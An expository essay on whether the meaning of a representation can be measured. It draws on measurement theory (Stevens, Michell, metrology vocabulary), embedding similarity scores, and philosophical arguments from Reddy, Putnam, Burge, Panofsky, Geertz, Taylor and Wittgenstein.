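# Whether the Meaning of a Representation Can Be Measured

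## What meaning, representation and measurement are

A representation is a state or object that stands for something else. Words, pictures, road signs and maps are all representations. Many neuroscientists hold that patterns of firing in the brain are representations, and many computer scientists think the same of the numbers inside an artificial neural network. The meaning of a representation, which philosophers also call its content, is what the representation is about. The entry on meaning in OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines the meaning of an expression as the idea or message it communicates.

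Some philosophers, linguists and anthropologists deny that meaning can be measured, because they think that it does not come in amounts, that it is not in the sign itself, or that only people who know the surrounding ideas and practices can grasp it. Other researchers try to quantify it anyway. They count how often words occur together, train statistical models to guess from a brain scan what a person is looking at, or attach labels to parts of a neural network. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "measure" can refer to several different achievements and "meaning cannot be measured" can express several different claims.

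### Vehicle and content

The word "burro" means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses this example in *Situated Neural Representations* (2022) to show that the same letters or sounds can have different meanings in different languages. The letters or sounds are the representation's vehicle, or physical side, and the meaning is its content. Weighing the ink or examining the letters under a microscope would not reveal whether the word means butter or donkey.

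Piccinini thinks the most plausible explanation is that the word "burro" gets its content from the people who speak each language. Philosophers call such borrowed content derived. But if those speakers think by means of representations in their brains, the brain states cannot all borrow their content too, or the borrowing would never end. Some content has to be original, and there is no consensus on how a brain state could have it. The example shows that the vehicle does not fix the content of a word, but whether the same is true of neurons depends on what original content turns out to be. OECS describes the internal states of current AI systems as "largely parasitic on human meaning", which would make them more like the word than like the brain.

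Piccinini also raises a puzzle about causation that bears on measurement. The usual explanation of why his dog Cinnamon licks his face is that something in her brain represents that he is back home. But the firing of neurons moves her tongue, and the fact that the firing is about his return seems to play no further causal role. Piccinini believes he can solve this by treating content as one of the brain state's causal powers. Until someone does, a scanner or an electrode is in the same position as the tongue, responding to the vehicle, which here is the neural firing. Anyone who claims to have measured content must also explain how to get from the instrument's reading to what the state is about.

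### What measuring requires

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. One member objected that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of a stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations means. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had used as its test case, replied with a broader definition of measurement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he defined measurement in the broadest sense as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. He distinguished four kinds of scale, which result from different rules.

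| Scale | What the researcher must be able to establish | Changes to the numbers that do no harm | Example from Stevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things belong to the same class | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Also, which of two things is greater | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also, whether two differences are equal | x′ = ax + b | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
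| Ratio | Also, whether two ratios are equal | x′ = ax | Length, weight |

The third column shows which statements make sense on a scale. Calling 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C doesn't make sense, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Saying that one length is twice another does make sense, because the ratio is the same in inches and feet.

Words can easily be placed on some of these scales. Sorting words into animals and foods gives a nominal scale. Ranking "wolf", "cow" and "butter" by how close each is in meaning to "dog" gives an ordinal scale. An interval scale would require showing that the difference in closeness between "wolf" and "cow" is as large as some other difference, and it is not obvious how to show this.

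Stevens acknowledged that many people would find it absurd to call nominal numbering measurement, and he did not dispute the objection. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the same objection in his review of Joel Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology*, where he points out that social security numbers are measurements of people by Stevens's definition.

Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, rejects the definition altogether. For Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, to measure is to discover or estimate the ratio between some magnitude of a quantitative attribute and a unit of the same attribute. An attribute is quantitative only if it has a certain internal structure, which he states in five conditions adapted from the mathematician Otto Hölder:

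- For any two magnitudes a and b, either a = b or a third magnitude c makes up the difference, so that a = b + c or b = a + c.
- The order of the parts makes no difference: a + b = b + a.
- The grouping of the parts makes no difference either: a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c.
- Between any two different magnitudes lies another.
- The series has no gaps: every non-empty set of magnitudes that has an upper bound has a least upper bound.

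Hölder proved in 1901 that, given this structure, for any a and b there is a positive real number r such that a = r·b. That number is the measure of a in units of b. The plus sign here means that one magnitude is made up entirely of two separate parts. Researchers can check this for rods by laying them end to end in one order and then in the other. They can't do this for temperature or density, but physicists have indirect evidence of additive structure in these cases. Stevens, too, thought that measurement can do without physical addition. The two men differ over whether a researcher must test for quantitative structure before claiming to measure.

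Michell divides measurement into a scientific task, finding out whether an attribute is quantitative, and an instrumental task, building a procedure that estimates its magnitudes. He calls carrying out only the instrumental task "at best speculation and, at worst, a pretence at science". In the psychology library of a European university, he found 44 books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 followed Stevens's pattern, and none came close to the definition that physical scientists use.

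On at least one familiar analysis, meaning does not satisfy all of these conditions. OECS reports a theory of Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor that breaks concepts into features, as in "boy = young + male + human". As in addition, the order and grouping of the features don't matter. On the same pattern, "girl" is young + female + human. Neither meaning is the other with something added, so Michell's first condition fails. Counting the features gives three for both words, so the count measures how many features a meaning has but not what makes "boy" mean boy. Measures of other attributes of meanings, such as how vague or how similar they are, may also leave out the meanings themselves.

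Not everyone accepts such a strict standard. The online course text *Measurement Theory* reports a reply by Denny Borsboom and his co-authors, who hold that modern psychometrics already has useful tools, above all item response theory. This is a family of statistical models that relate a person's test answers to an underlying trait. According to the text, the tension is between fitting such a model and showing that the attribute has the structure the model assumes. Even the lenient side has to propose a model that could turn out to fit badly.

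The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which standardises laboratory vocabulary, takes a position between Stevens and Michell. Its *VIM3 2.1 measurement* defines measurement as experimentally obtaining values for a quantity, and adds that measurement does not apply to nominal properties, which have no magnitude. The 2026 draft of the next edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, keeps the definition and still counts ordinal properties as quantities, although their differences and ratios cannot be compared. One commenter on the new edition wanted to include nominal properties as well. JCGM refused because "nominal quantity" contradicts a century of usage and treats "quantity" as a synonym of "property". From here on, this report uses "quantity" more narrowly than JCGM does, to mean an attribute whose amounts have comparable differences or ratios.

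### Detecting, classifying and quantifying

In a medical laboratory, a virus test detects whether a virus is present, and blood typing classifies blood by group. A cholesterol test quantifies the cholesterol in blood, with a result such as 4.5 millimoles per litre.

Blood groups are the most useful case for thinking about meaning. *Nominal properties* (Nordin, 2021), a presentation for the committee's working group, describes how laboratories identify them by mixing red blood cells with antibodies and looking for clumping. One person cannot have more of group AB than another, but the result is still right or wrong, and the laboratory can state its reliability as the probability that it matches a reference value. In one of Nordin's hypothetical examples, a procedure assigns a coronavirus sample to the variant B.1.1.7 with a probability of 0.995. This number describes the reliability of the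 procedure, not the proportion of the variant in the sample.

The same caution applies to a program that labels a photograph "dog, 0.9". The 0.9 is the program's confidence in the label. If the program labels 90 out of 100 photographs correctly, the 90 is on a ratio scale because it is a count, but it measures only the number of successes.

Things that people now sort into classes may still turn out to have amounts. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists the colour of a paint sample as an example in its entry *nominal property*, but notes that a pure colour has a measurable wavelength. Physicists found a quantity behind something that people had long sorted by name. A critic who says that meanings are only categories has to allow that the same could happen with meaning, but those who claim to measure meaning have to find the quantity.

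### Three claims that come apart

People who deny that meaning can be measured are usually making more than one claim. The no-quantity claim is that meaning does not come in amounts. OECS comes close to this when it denies that meaning reduces to information in the sense of quantifiable content, as in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The no-extraction claim is that meaning is not in the vehicle, so nobody can extract it by examining the vehicle alone. The familiarity claim is that a person can grasp the meaning of a representation only by being familiar with the associations and practices around it. This is close to the view that meaning is use.

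Even if the no-quantity claim is true of "dog", which is a category and has no unit, it might still be possible to detect from the state of a brain or a network that the state is about dogs and not about cats. A property can be present in a thing without having an amount. For example, Electropedia counts the sequence of amino acids in a protein chain as a nominal property, and a chemist can read that sequence from the molecule without asking anybody what it stands for.

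Money is the reverse case. A twenty-euro note is worth exactly twice as much as a ten-euro note, but nobody can find that worth by analyzing the note, because it depends on what people accept in payment. If meaning were like money, it would come in amounts, but nobody could find it by examining the vehicle.

The familiarity claim is independent of both. Someone who knows no Spanish can look up "burro" in a dictionary. This is consistent with the no-extraction claim, since the dictionary is outside the vehicle, but it seems to count against the familiarity claim. Defenders of the familiarity claim can answer that the reader understands the entry only because of a long acquaintance with the word "donkey", and the example is a problem for them only if that answer fails. Conversely, a meaning could be in the vehicle and still be invisible to outsiders, just as a fracture is on an X-ray film but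 only people with training can see it. Familiarity doesn't rule out amounts either. Stevens based his loudness scale on listeners' judgements of how many times louder one tone was than another. Only people who hear could make those judgements, and he held that they produced a ratio scale.

### Networks, activations and embeddings

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a great many small steps. In each step a unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum:

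a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation on that input. For example, with inputs 4 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, a constant of zero and a function that turns negative sums into zero, the activation is 1. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the activations of an earlier one. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the output comes close to a target, such as the next word of a text.

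Activations are vehicles, the things that carry content. Researchers with access to a network can read them to many decimal places, which no one can do with a brain. But measuring a vehicle precisely does not by itself measure its content, just as weighing the ink in the word "burro" does not measure what the word means.

An embedding is a list of numbers that places a word or a text in a space where similar uses lie close together. Researchers often compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to a habit among social scientists and language researchers of renaming such a score "novelty" or "creativity" without establishing construct validity, which is evidence that a measure tracks the concept (the construct) it is supposed to track.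 To establish it, researchers have to show that the measure correlates with measures of related things and that it does not merely follow something else, such as topic, style or length.

The algebra shows how a score can go wrong. Suppose, generously, that each embedding splits cleanly into a part c for the construct and a part z for everything else. The cosine similarity of two texts is then

(c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) × √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²))

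Suppose two papers are exact opposites on the construct, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, but share a topic, with the same z of length 10. Their similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. The papers look almost identical because the shared topic outweighs the construct, which is what the researcher wanted to know about.

Li and colleagues also argue that training without labels cannot make the clean split. If the hidden factors follow a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction, rotating their axes gives a model that fits the texts equally well, so the data cannot identify the axis for novelty. A real embedding model need not satisfy that assumption, so the proof is a weaker warning about practice than the worked case. Their proposed remedies include rewriting a text to remove the construct but keep the topic, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's.

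Stevens's scales also apply to cosine scores. An analyst who uses the scores only to find a word's nearest neighbours could cube every score and get the same neighbours. By Stevens's test, the scores then serve as an ordinal scale, even if they are computed to many decimal places.

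## The case that meaning is not contained in a sign

The case for the no-extraction claim rests not only on words like "burro" but also on a linguist's study of how English speakers describe communication, and on thought experiments that extend the claim from ink and sound to thoughts.

### The conduit metaphor

English speakers talk as if words contained ideas. They say that they put ideas into words, get their thoughts across, or find someone's words hollow. In *The conduit metaphor*, first published in 1979, the linguist Michael Reddy (1993) collected such expressions and found that most fit a single picture, in which speakers put thoughts into words, the words carry the thoughts to other people, and listeners take them out. Marks and sounds have no insides, so this picture cannot be literally true. Reddy thinks listeners instead use words to build something like a copy of the speaker's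 thought from their own mental material.

He counted about 140 expressions that depend on the metaphor and 30 to 40 that avoid it, and estimated conservatively that it underlies at least 70% of the English vocabulary for communication. He admitted that it is often hard to decide what belongs on the list. The count also doesn't show that the metaphor misleads anyone, since people can say that the sun rises without believing that it moves.

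His better evidence is the word "poem". In "the poem has five lines and forty words", it refers to a text. In "that poem was so depressing", it usually refers to what a reader assembles from the text, and each reader assembles their own. Anyone who thinks the text contains what readers assemble will not notice that the word has changed its meaning. Someone who wants to measure the poem has to notice, because the forty words are easy to count but what the reader found depressing is not in the text.

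Reddy found the same confusion in discussions of Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In that theory, the sender and the receiver must both have the code and the list of possible messages before a signal is useful. The signal lets the receiver pick the right message from the list, but it doesn't contain a copy of the message. Even so, researchers talk about "information content" and about "decoding" a signal. Neuroscientists now use "decoder" for a model that predicts a stimulus from brain activity. If Reddy is right, the name suggests that the content was in the activity and the model extracted it.

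### The toolmakers

Reddy offers a story, the toolmakers paradigm, to replace the metaphor. In it, people live in a huge compound shaped like a wagon wheel, with walls along the spokes and one person in each wedge. Every wedge has trees, plants, rocks and water, but in different amounts. A machine at the hub passes sheets of paper between wedges. The residents cannot visit each other, shout over the walls or exchange samples of what they make, so they know about each other only what they can infer from the sheets.

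Person A lives among trees and has built a rake with a wooden head to clear away leaves. He draws instructions for it, without thinking to specify wood, and sends copies to B, C and D. B lives among rocks, so he starts to make the head out of stone. It is so heavy that he decides the tool must be for digging small rocks out of a field, and that A must be very strong. He changes the head to two large prongs and sends everyone his own instructions. C, who wants to clear a swamp, uses the drawings to make a hoe, and D, who fishes, makes a gaff.

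A builds B's rock-pick out of wood, finds little use for it and worries that B has misunderstood the rake. He sends more detailed drawings, but A's and B's instructions still don't fit together. A is about to give up when, rubbing two pebbles together in frustration, he thinks to draw new instructions with symbols for rock and wood. Both men then understand the rake and many of the older drawings.

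The toolmakers can exchange only paper. Each man has to rebuild the tool from local materials and guess its purpose and something about the person who drew it. If the conduit metaphor were accurate, the hub would contain a duplicating machine. A would put his rake into a chamber, identical rakes would appear in the other wedges, and nobody would have to guess anything. People who accept that metaphor expect communication to succeed and look for an explanation when it fails, whereas for the toolmakers failure is normal and success takes work. In *problematic metaphors*, a post to an email list for humanities scholars, McCarty (2006) quotes Reddy's conclusion about books: "There are no ideas whatsoever in any libraries."

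As an argument, the story comes to this:

1. Only signals pass between people.
2. A person who receives a signal uses it as instructions for building a thought out of material that he or she already has.
3. People with different material can build different thoughts from the same signal.
4. Therefore the thought is not in the signal.

Reddy says that he does not want to argue too hard for either model, and the story illustrates the premises more than it supports them. It also has a happy ending. A and B come to agree although nothing but paper has passed between them. They could do this because both of them had wood and rock, and because they kept exchanging sheets. One sheet was not enough, but many sheets and a partly shared world were. (Whether the relations among enough signs could do the job without the shared world is a separate question.)

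Someone who cannot read knitting notation cannot use a pattern to make a sock. A knitter can tell that the pattern is for a sock and not a scarf, though she can be wrong. She uses knowledge that is not on the paper, as the no-extraction claim requires, but she is still finding out what the pattern means, and other knitters can check her answer.

### An ant, two planets and a sore thigh

So far the meaning could still be in the builder's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam denied this too. One of his examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* retells, is an ant that by accident traces a picture of Winston Churchill in the sand. Few people would claim that the ant has represented Churchill. The argument is short:

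1. The ant's line could have exactly the same shape as a line that an artist draws as a portrait of Churchill.
2. The artist's line represents Churchill and the ant's line does not.
3. Therefore the shape of a line does not settle whether it represents Churchill.

A face-recognition program might well label both lines "Churchill" with equal confidence because both resemble him, even though the ant was not depicting Churchill.

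Putnam's explanation is that a term refers to an object only if the two are causally connected in an appropriate way. The ant example doesn't establish this by itself, because the ant also had no intention of drawing anybody, and perhaps that is what was missing. But an intention to draw Churchill is already about Churchill, so we would still need to explain what makes the intention about him. Piccinini described the same regress for borrowed content.

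Putnam's best-known example, from *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), uses a speaker's state of mind instead of a line in the sand. He imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans is not H₂O but a compound whose long chemical formula he shortens to XYZ. People there call it "water", and it tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth at that time, and Oscar₂, his double on Twin Earth, has the same thoughts and feelings.

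1. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ are in the same psychological state when they say "water".
2. Oscar₁'s word is true only of H₂O, and Oscar₂'s word is true only of XYZ.
3. Words that are true of different things differ in meaning.
4. Therefore a speaker's psychological state does not settle what the speaker's words mean.

One objection to the second premise is that in 1750 "water" might have covered both liquids. Putnam replies that someone who points at a glass and says "this is called water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff people around them call water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker takes the definition back. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a long investigation. So an English speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake, even though nobody alive could have corrected it. Putnam's reply relies on an intuition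 about how people use such words, and a reader who doesn't share it can resist the reply.

A more pedantic problem with the first premise is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar₂ cannot be an exact copy of Oscar₁. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he says "elm", he means elms. Suppose Twin Earth differs only in that the two words are swapped. His double there, identical molecule for molecule, says "elm" and means beeches. Putnam concludes, "Cut the pie any way you like, 'meanings' just ain't in the head!" Middlebury Prism's *What is the meaning of "meaning"?* sensibly qualifies this to say that meanings are not wholly in the head.

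In the elm example, meaning depends on other people rather than on chemistry. Tyler Burge made this dependence central to *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). Burge describes a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years. The man then comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and inner history, in a community where everyone, including doctors, also uses "arthritis" for some ailments outside the joints.

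1. The man's inner state is the same in both communities.
2. In the actual community he has a false belief about arthritis. In the imagined one he has no belief about arthritis at all, since the word there stands for a different condition, and what he believes may be true.
3. Therefore the content of his belief depends partly on how his community uses the word.

Burge's conclusion partly resembles Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that meaning is use, but it covers the content of private beliefs as well as public words. Critics usually attack the second premise. They say that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh has his own concept instead of the ordinary one, and is wrong only about which word goes with it. Burge points out that the man accepts the doctor's correction. If he had been using his own concept, he could have insisted that his belief was true and that he had just chosen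 the wrong word.

Externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker, has an awkward consequence for self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* traces one line of the debate about externalism and scepticism to a 1991 paper by Michael McKinsey. His worry was roughly that if Oscar₁ could know by reflection alone both that he was thinking about water and that such a thought requires water to exist, he could prove that water exists without investigating the world. *Brains in a Vat*, a critique of Putnam's 1981 chapter of the same name, objects instead that the assumptions behind Putnam's argument for his theory of reference would leave us unable to know what we mean or think.

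This affects researchers who ask people what they are thinking. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ can both truthfully answer "water". A researcher who doesn't know which planet the speaker lives on cannot tell from the answer which liquid he is thinking about.

### Weight also depends on surroundings

Even if all these arguments succeed, it does not follow that nobody can measure meaning. Take a bag that holds one kilogram of sugar. Its weight is the force with which gravity pulls on it, W = m × g, where m is the mass and g is the strength of gravity. On Earth g is about 9.8 newtons per kilogram, so the bag weighs 9.8 newtons. On the Moon g is about 1.6, so an identical bag weighs 1.6 newtons. An argument in Putnam's style would run:

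1. The two bags are exact duplicates.
2. They differ in weight.
3. Therefore what is in the bag does not settle its weight.

The argument is sound, and a shopkeeper can still measure the weight with a spring scale.

A scale can weigh a bag of sugar because both are in the same gravity. A chemist who had the sugar but did not know which planet the bag was on could not work out its weight. To measure meaning this way, a researcher would have to account for what is in the local lakes, who taught the speaker the word and how doctors use it. No instrument responds to all of this as a spring responds to gravity, and nobody has a formula for meaning like m × g for weight. The comparison shows that something can depend on its surroundings and still be measured, but not that meaning comes in amounts, as weight does.

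Surroundings can also be constant enough to ignore. Gravity varies by only about half a percent over the Earth's surface, so for most purposes a shopkeeper can work out a bag's weight from its mass. A researcher who studies people in one town may be able to treat their surroundings as constant too, since they all drink H₂O and visit the same doctors. Differences between their brain states might then be a good guide to differences in content. The same method could mislead in a community where the same words have different meanings. Even within one community, it would have trouble with a word like "elm". A scan might reveal that Putnam had the word in mind, but the researchers would have to ask a botanist which trees it referred to.

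### What might remain inside

Both Oscars go to the well when they are thirsty, and a psychologist would explain their behaviour in the same way. Internalists, who think that at least some content depends only on what is inside the thinker, take this as a sign that the two men share an important kind of content, which they call narrow content. The name comes from Putnam's distinction between wide and narrow psychological states. A narrow state requires nothing to exist outside the person who has it. Jealousy, in the ordinary sense, is a wide state because it requires that another person exist. In the sugar example, narrow content would correspond to the bag's mass, which stays the same wherever the bag is taken.

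The word "here" suggests how this could work. It picks out one place when someone says it in Oslo and another in Rome, but it seems to have the same meaning in both cities. If so, words that pick out different things need not differ in meaning, and the third premise of the Twin Earth argument is false. Jerry Fodor, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), proposed that narrow content is a function, a rule that takes the surroundings as input and gives ordinary content as output:

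f(Earth) = H₂O, f(Twin Earth) = XYZ

Both Oscars have the same f, and they think about different liquids because they live in different places.

It is hard to say what f is in any particular case. "The clear liquid in the lakes" fails because "liquid" and "lake" are public words, so Burge's argument applies to them too. The only difference between "elm" and "beech" in Putnam's head is the word, so the narrow content would be something like "the tree that people around here call 'elm'". A botanist would not accept that as the meaning of "elm". Putnam also doubted that psychologists would find useful laws about narrow states, and cited "three centuries of failure of mentalistic psychology" as evidence. Fodor himself decided in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that he did not need narrow content.

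If narrow content exists, the no-extraction claim has an exception for brains, though not for ink. Someone who examined Oscar₁'s brain with a theory connecting neural firing to f might find all the content he shares with Oscar₂. They would still have to look outside his head to learn that he was thinking about H₂O. So the examples prove at most that inspecting the vehicle alone cannot settle the whole content. They do not rule out a method that also uses the vehicle's history and surroundings. A researcher who records someone's brain while knowing what that person is looking at is already using more than the vehicle.

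## The case that understanding needs familiarity with shared practices

A researcher who is free to look at a sign's surroundings still has to know which parts matter. Defenders of the familiarity claim think only people acquainted with the ideas and customs around the sign know this. They disagree about how people gain this familiarity, which affects whether a machine could gain it too.

### Lifting a hat

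The art historian Erwin Panofsky, in *Meaning in the Visual Arts*, imagines an acquaintance who greets him in the street by lifting his hat. As pure form, this is a change in a pattern of colours, lines and volumes. A camera could record all of it, including how high the hat rises and for how long, but the man could make the same movement to cool his head. Panofsky adds that an ancient Greek could not have known that lifting a hat is polite.

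Panofsky sorts the meanings of the gesture into levels and applies the same levels to paintings. Each level requires a different kind of familiarity, and he proposes a way to check for mistakes at each one.

| Level | In the hat example | What the interpreter must be familiar with | How to check a reading of a painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, factual | A man lifts his hat | Everyday objects and events | Find out how artists of the period depicted objects and events |
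| Primary, expressional | He is in a good mood, or unfriendly | The same, with some sensitivity to people | The same |
| Conventional | He is greeting someone politely | Customs or, for paintings, stories and themes | Find out which objects and events artists of the period used for which themes |
| Intrinsic | He is a certain kind of person, from a certain period and class | How human minds tend to work | Compare other documents from the same person, period or country |

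Even the factual meaning goes beyond what the camera records, because a viewer has to know what men and hats are. The conventional meaning also requires knowledge of a particular society. Panofsky explains the custom of taking off a hat in greeting as a relic of the Middle Ages, when armed men took off their helmets to show that they came in peace. Konečný (2021), in *On the Construction and Sources of Erwin Panofsky's Iconology*, traces this explanation to a 1908 book by the literary historian Karl Borinski. Borinski asked who still thinks of helmets when taking off a hat. Presumably hardly anyone did, yet people still greeted each other this way. So a viewer has to know how people use the gesture but doesn't need to know its history.

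One greeting is not enough to show the intrinsic meaning, so Panofsky would combine many observations of the man with general knowledge of his period, nation and class. He compares the ability to do this to a doctor's skill in diagnosis. He admits that it is subjective, so he wants to check its results more carefully than those for the other kinds of meaning.

### Checking a reading

In a painting by Rogier van der Weyden, a small child hovers in the sky. The child must be an apparition, since nothing is holding him up. A miniature from around the year 1000 shows a whole city with nothing under it, but this is the real city of Nain, and the image doesn't depict a miracle holding it up. The miniature's blank background, unlike the sky in the later painting, doesn't represent real space. Measuring the gaps under the child and the city would not reveal this difference. Panofsky thinks experienced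 viewers allow for the style of the period without noticing that they do.

His best example of a correction is a picture by the seventeenth-century Venetian painter Francesco Maffei. It shows a young woman holding a sword in one hand and a dish with a man's head on it in the other. An earlier scholar had published it as Salome with the head of John the Baptist. In the Bible, Salome receives the head on a dish but doesn't cut it off herself. Judith does behead Holofernes, but his head goes into a sack, so neither story explains both the sword and the dish.

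Panofsky looked for earlier pictures whose subject was certain for some other reason, such as the presence of Judith's maid. He found several sixteenth-century Judiths with a charger and no Salome with a sword, so he concluded that Maffei had painted Judith. This was ordinary evidence, and it could have supported Salome instead. But nobody could have sorted the earlier pictures without knowing both stories. Even people who knew them made mistakes. A Berlin museum had listed one of these Judiths as a Salome despite the maid.

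The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called what the viewer brings to such a picture collateral acquaintance, or collateral observation. He meant previous acquaintance with what a sign is about, not knowledge of the sign system, such as English grammar. One of his examples is the sentence "Hamlet was mad". To understand it and learn something about madness from it, a reader must already know that people are sometimes mad, from having seen or read about mad people.

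Peirce allows that a reader can learn about madness from books, but books also consist of signs, so the same problem arises as with looking up "burro" in a dictionary. The reader must probably have met something without the help of signs at some point, but the Hamlet example doesn't prove it. In practice, Panofsky accepts reading as a source of familiarity. Someone who knows nothing of Christianity will see Leonardo's *Last Supper* as an excited dinner party, and Panofsky's remedy is to read the Gospels.

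### A wink and a twitch

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), in *Thick Description*, borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy makes the same movement to parody the wink, and later practises his parody alone in front of a mirror. In every case, Ryle's "thin" description is that the boy contracts his right eyelids. A "thick" description also includes what the boy is doing, such as signalling to a friend or rehearsing a parody.

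In practice, winks, twitches and parodies of winks may not look identical. A parodist usually exaggerates, and a fast camera might pick up differences between a twitch and a deliberate movement. A program could then learn to sort most winks from most twitches, but it would be relying on a clue that usually accompanies winking. A boy can wink in an unusually twitchy way, and deliberately closing one eye wouldn't signal anything in a country where nobody winks.

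Geertz gives a more complicated example of his own, a story that a man in Morocco told him in 1968 about a Jewish trader named Cohen. In 1912, Berber tribesmen robbed Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a traditional trade pact, he could claim an indemnity, called *'ar*, of four or five times the value of the stolen goods, although the French had officially abolished such pacts. Cohen and the sheikh who was his partner in the pact seized the flocks of the robbers' tribe. After a long discussion, the tribe agreed to pay 500 sheep. The French didn't believe Cohen when he came back with them. They accused him of spying for rebel tribes, put him in prison and took the sheep.

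Everyone involved could have counted the sheep and got 500. Cohen and the two tribes saw the sheep as compensation, while the French saw them as evidence of treason, and more counting would not have settled the dispute. But people who knew the custom could see an amount that the French had missed, because the indemnity was a multiple of Cohen's loss.

If insiders know something that outsiders don't, perhaps someone could write it down. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough defined a culture as whatever a person has to know or believe to behave acceptably to its members, and his followers hoped to produce rules that would let a stranger pass for a native. Geertz correctly replies that knowing how to wink is not winking, just as knowing how to play the violin is not playing it. But a judge doesn't need to wink to tell winks from twitches, and Geertz himself thinks a good account of a culture should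 distinguish them. His objection leaves open whether a long enough list of rules could do that.

### Votes and surveys

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the philosopher Charles Taylor calls facts brute data if nobody can challenge them by offering another interpretation. He accepts that votes come close to being brute data. The rules of a meeting make a raised hand count as a vote, and if there is doubt, the chair can ask people whether they meant to vote for the motion.

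But a voter may also be saving the party's honour or defending free speech, and Taylor finds it hard to imagine a science of politics that ignores this. Political scientists have tried to turn such meanings into brute data with surveys. Suppose 70 out of 100 voters agree with the statement "I voted to defend free speech". The count is beyond dispute, but people can still question whether the statement captures what the voters were doing, since whoever wrote it had to rely on their own understanding of the voters.

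Taylor also gives the survey researchers' answer, which is that it doesn't matter where a statement came from because they are verifying a correlation. One study he cites found that politically active Americans were more likely to agree with statements that supposedly express the values behind their political system. That correlation seems to hold whatever anyone thinks of the hunches behind the questionnaire, but someone still has to interpret the statements to say whether they express those values.

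Taylor's deeper complaint is that surveys treat meanings as opinions held by individuals. Walking out of a room can count as breaking off negotiations only where people have a practice of negotiating, and that practice is not an opinion of the person who walks out. Researchers could survey what each party thinks of the negotiations, but to write the questions they would already have to assume that everyone knows what negotiating is.

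He also argues that such meanings depend on one another. An employee's manner can be respectful, cringing, mocking or insolent, and each of these words gets its boundaries from the others. They all make sense only in a society where some people give orders to others. If observers rated the employee's deference from 1 to 7, the ratings would make no sense to people without such ranks. Taylor compares these words to colour words, which also depend on contrasts with each other. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because a pure colour also has a wavelength. Nobody has found a similar quantity for insolence, but the colour example shows that a word can depend on contrasts and still have an underlying quantity.

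### Meaning as use

Geertz and Taylor both drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who said in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that in a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness* (De Queiroz, 2025) quotes a notebook entry from October 1914 in which he had already written that to recognise a sign one must pay attention to how people use it. In a 1946 manuscript he wrote that a sentence gets its particular sense from its use.

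One of Wittgenstein's examples is the phrase "five slabs" on a building site. It can be a report of how many slabs there are or an order to bring five, and he allows that the tone of voice could be the same. If it is a report and there are only four slabs, the speaker has made a mistake, but if it is an order and the assistant brings four, the mistake is the assistant's. Someone listening to a recording might not be able to tell which it was, but the workers would know from what they were doing.

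Wittgenstein remarked that even God, looking into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were talking about. Suppose a woman says "Tom is late" and pictures a tall man with a beard. If she knows two tall, bearded Toms, the picture fits both, but she means the one she has arranged to meet.

Someone might object that she could say at once which Tom she meant, and that whatever enables her to answer is already in her head. God could presumably foresee her answer, but that would mean working out what she would do with the name, which is close to what Wittgenstein meant by its use. If she answered with a surname, we could ask whom the surname stands for. The remark is persuasive about mental pictures but less so about anything else a brain might contain.

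Giosuè Baggio, who wrote the OECS entry on meaning, thinks this approach is backwards because meaning motivates use. A diner asks for "salt" rather than "sugar" because of what the words mean. If the meaning of "salt" were simply the diner's use of it, it could not explain that use.

A defender can answer that the meaning comes from other people's past use of the word and guides the diner now. Similarly, a shopkeeper accepts a banknote because other people have accepted such notes before. The answer works less well for a new word, which its inventor seems to understand before anyone else has used it.

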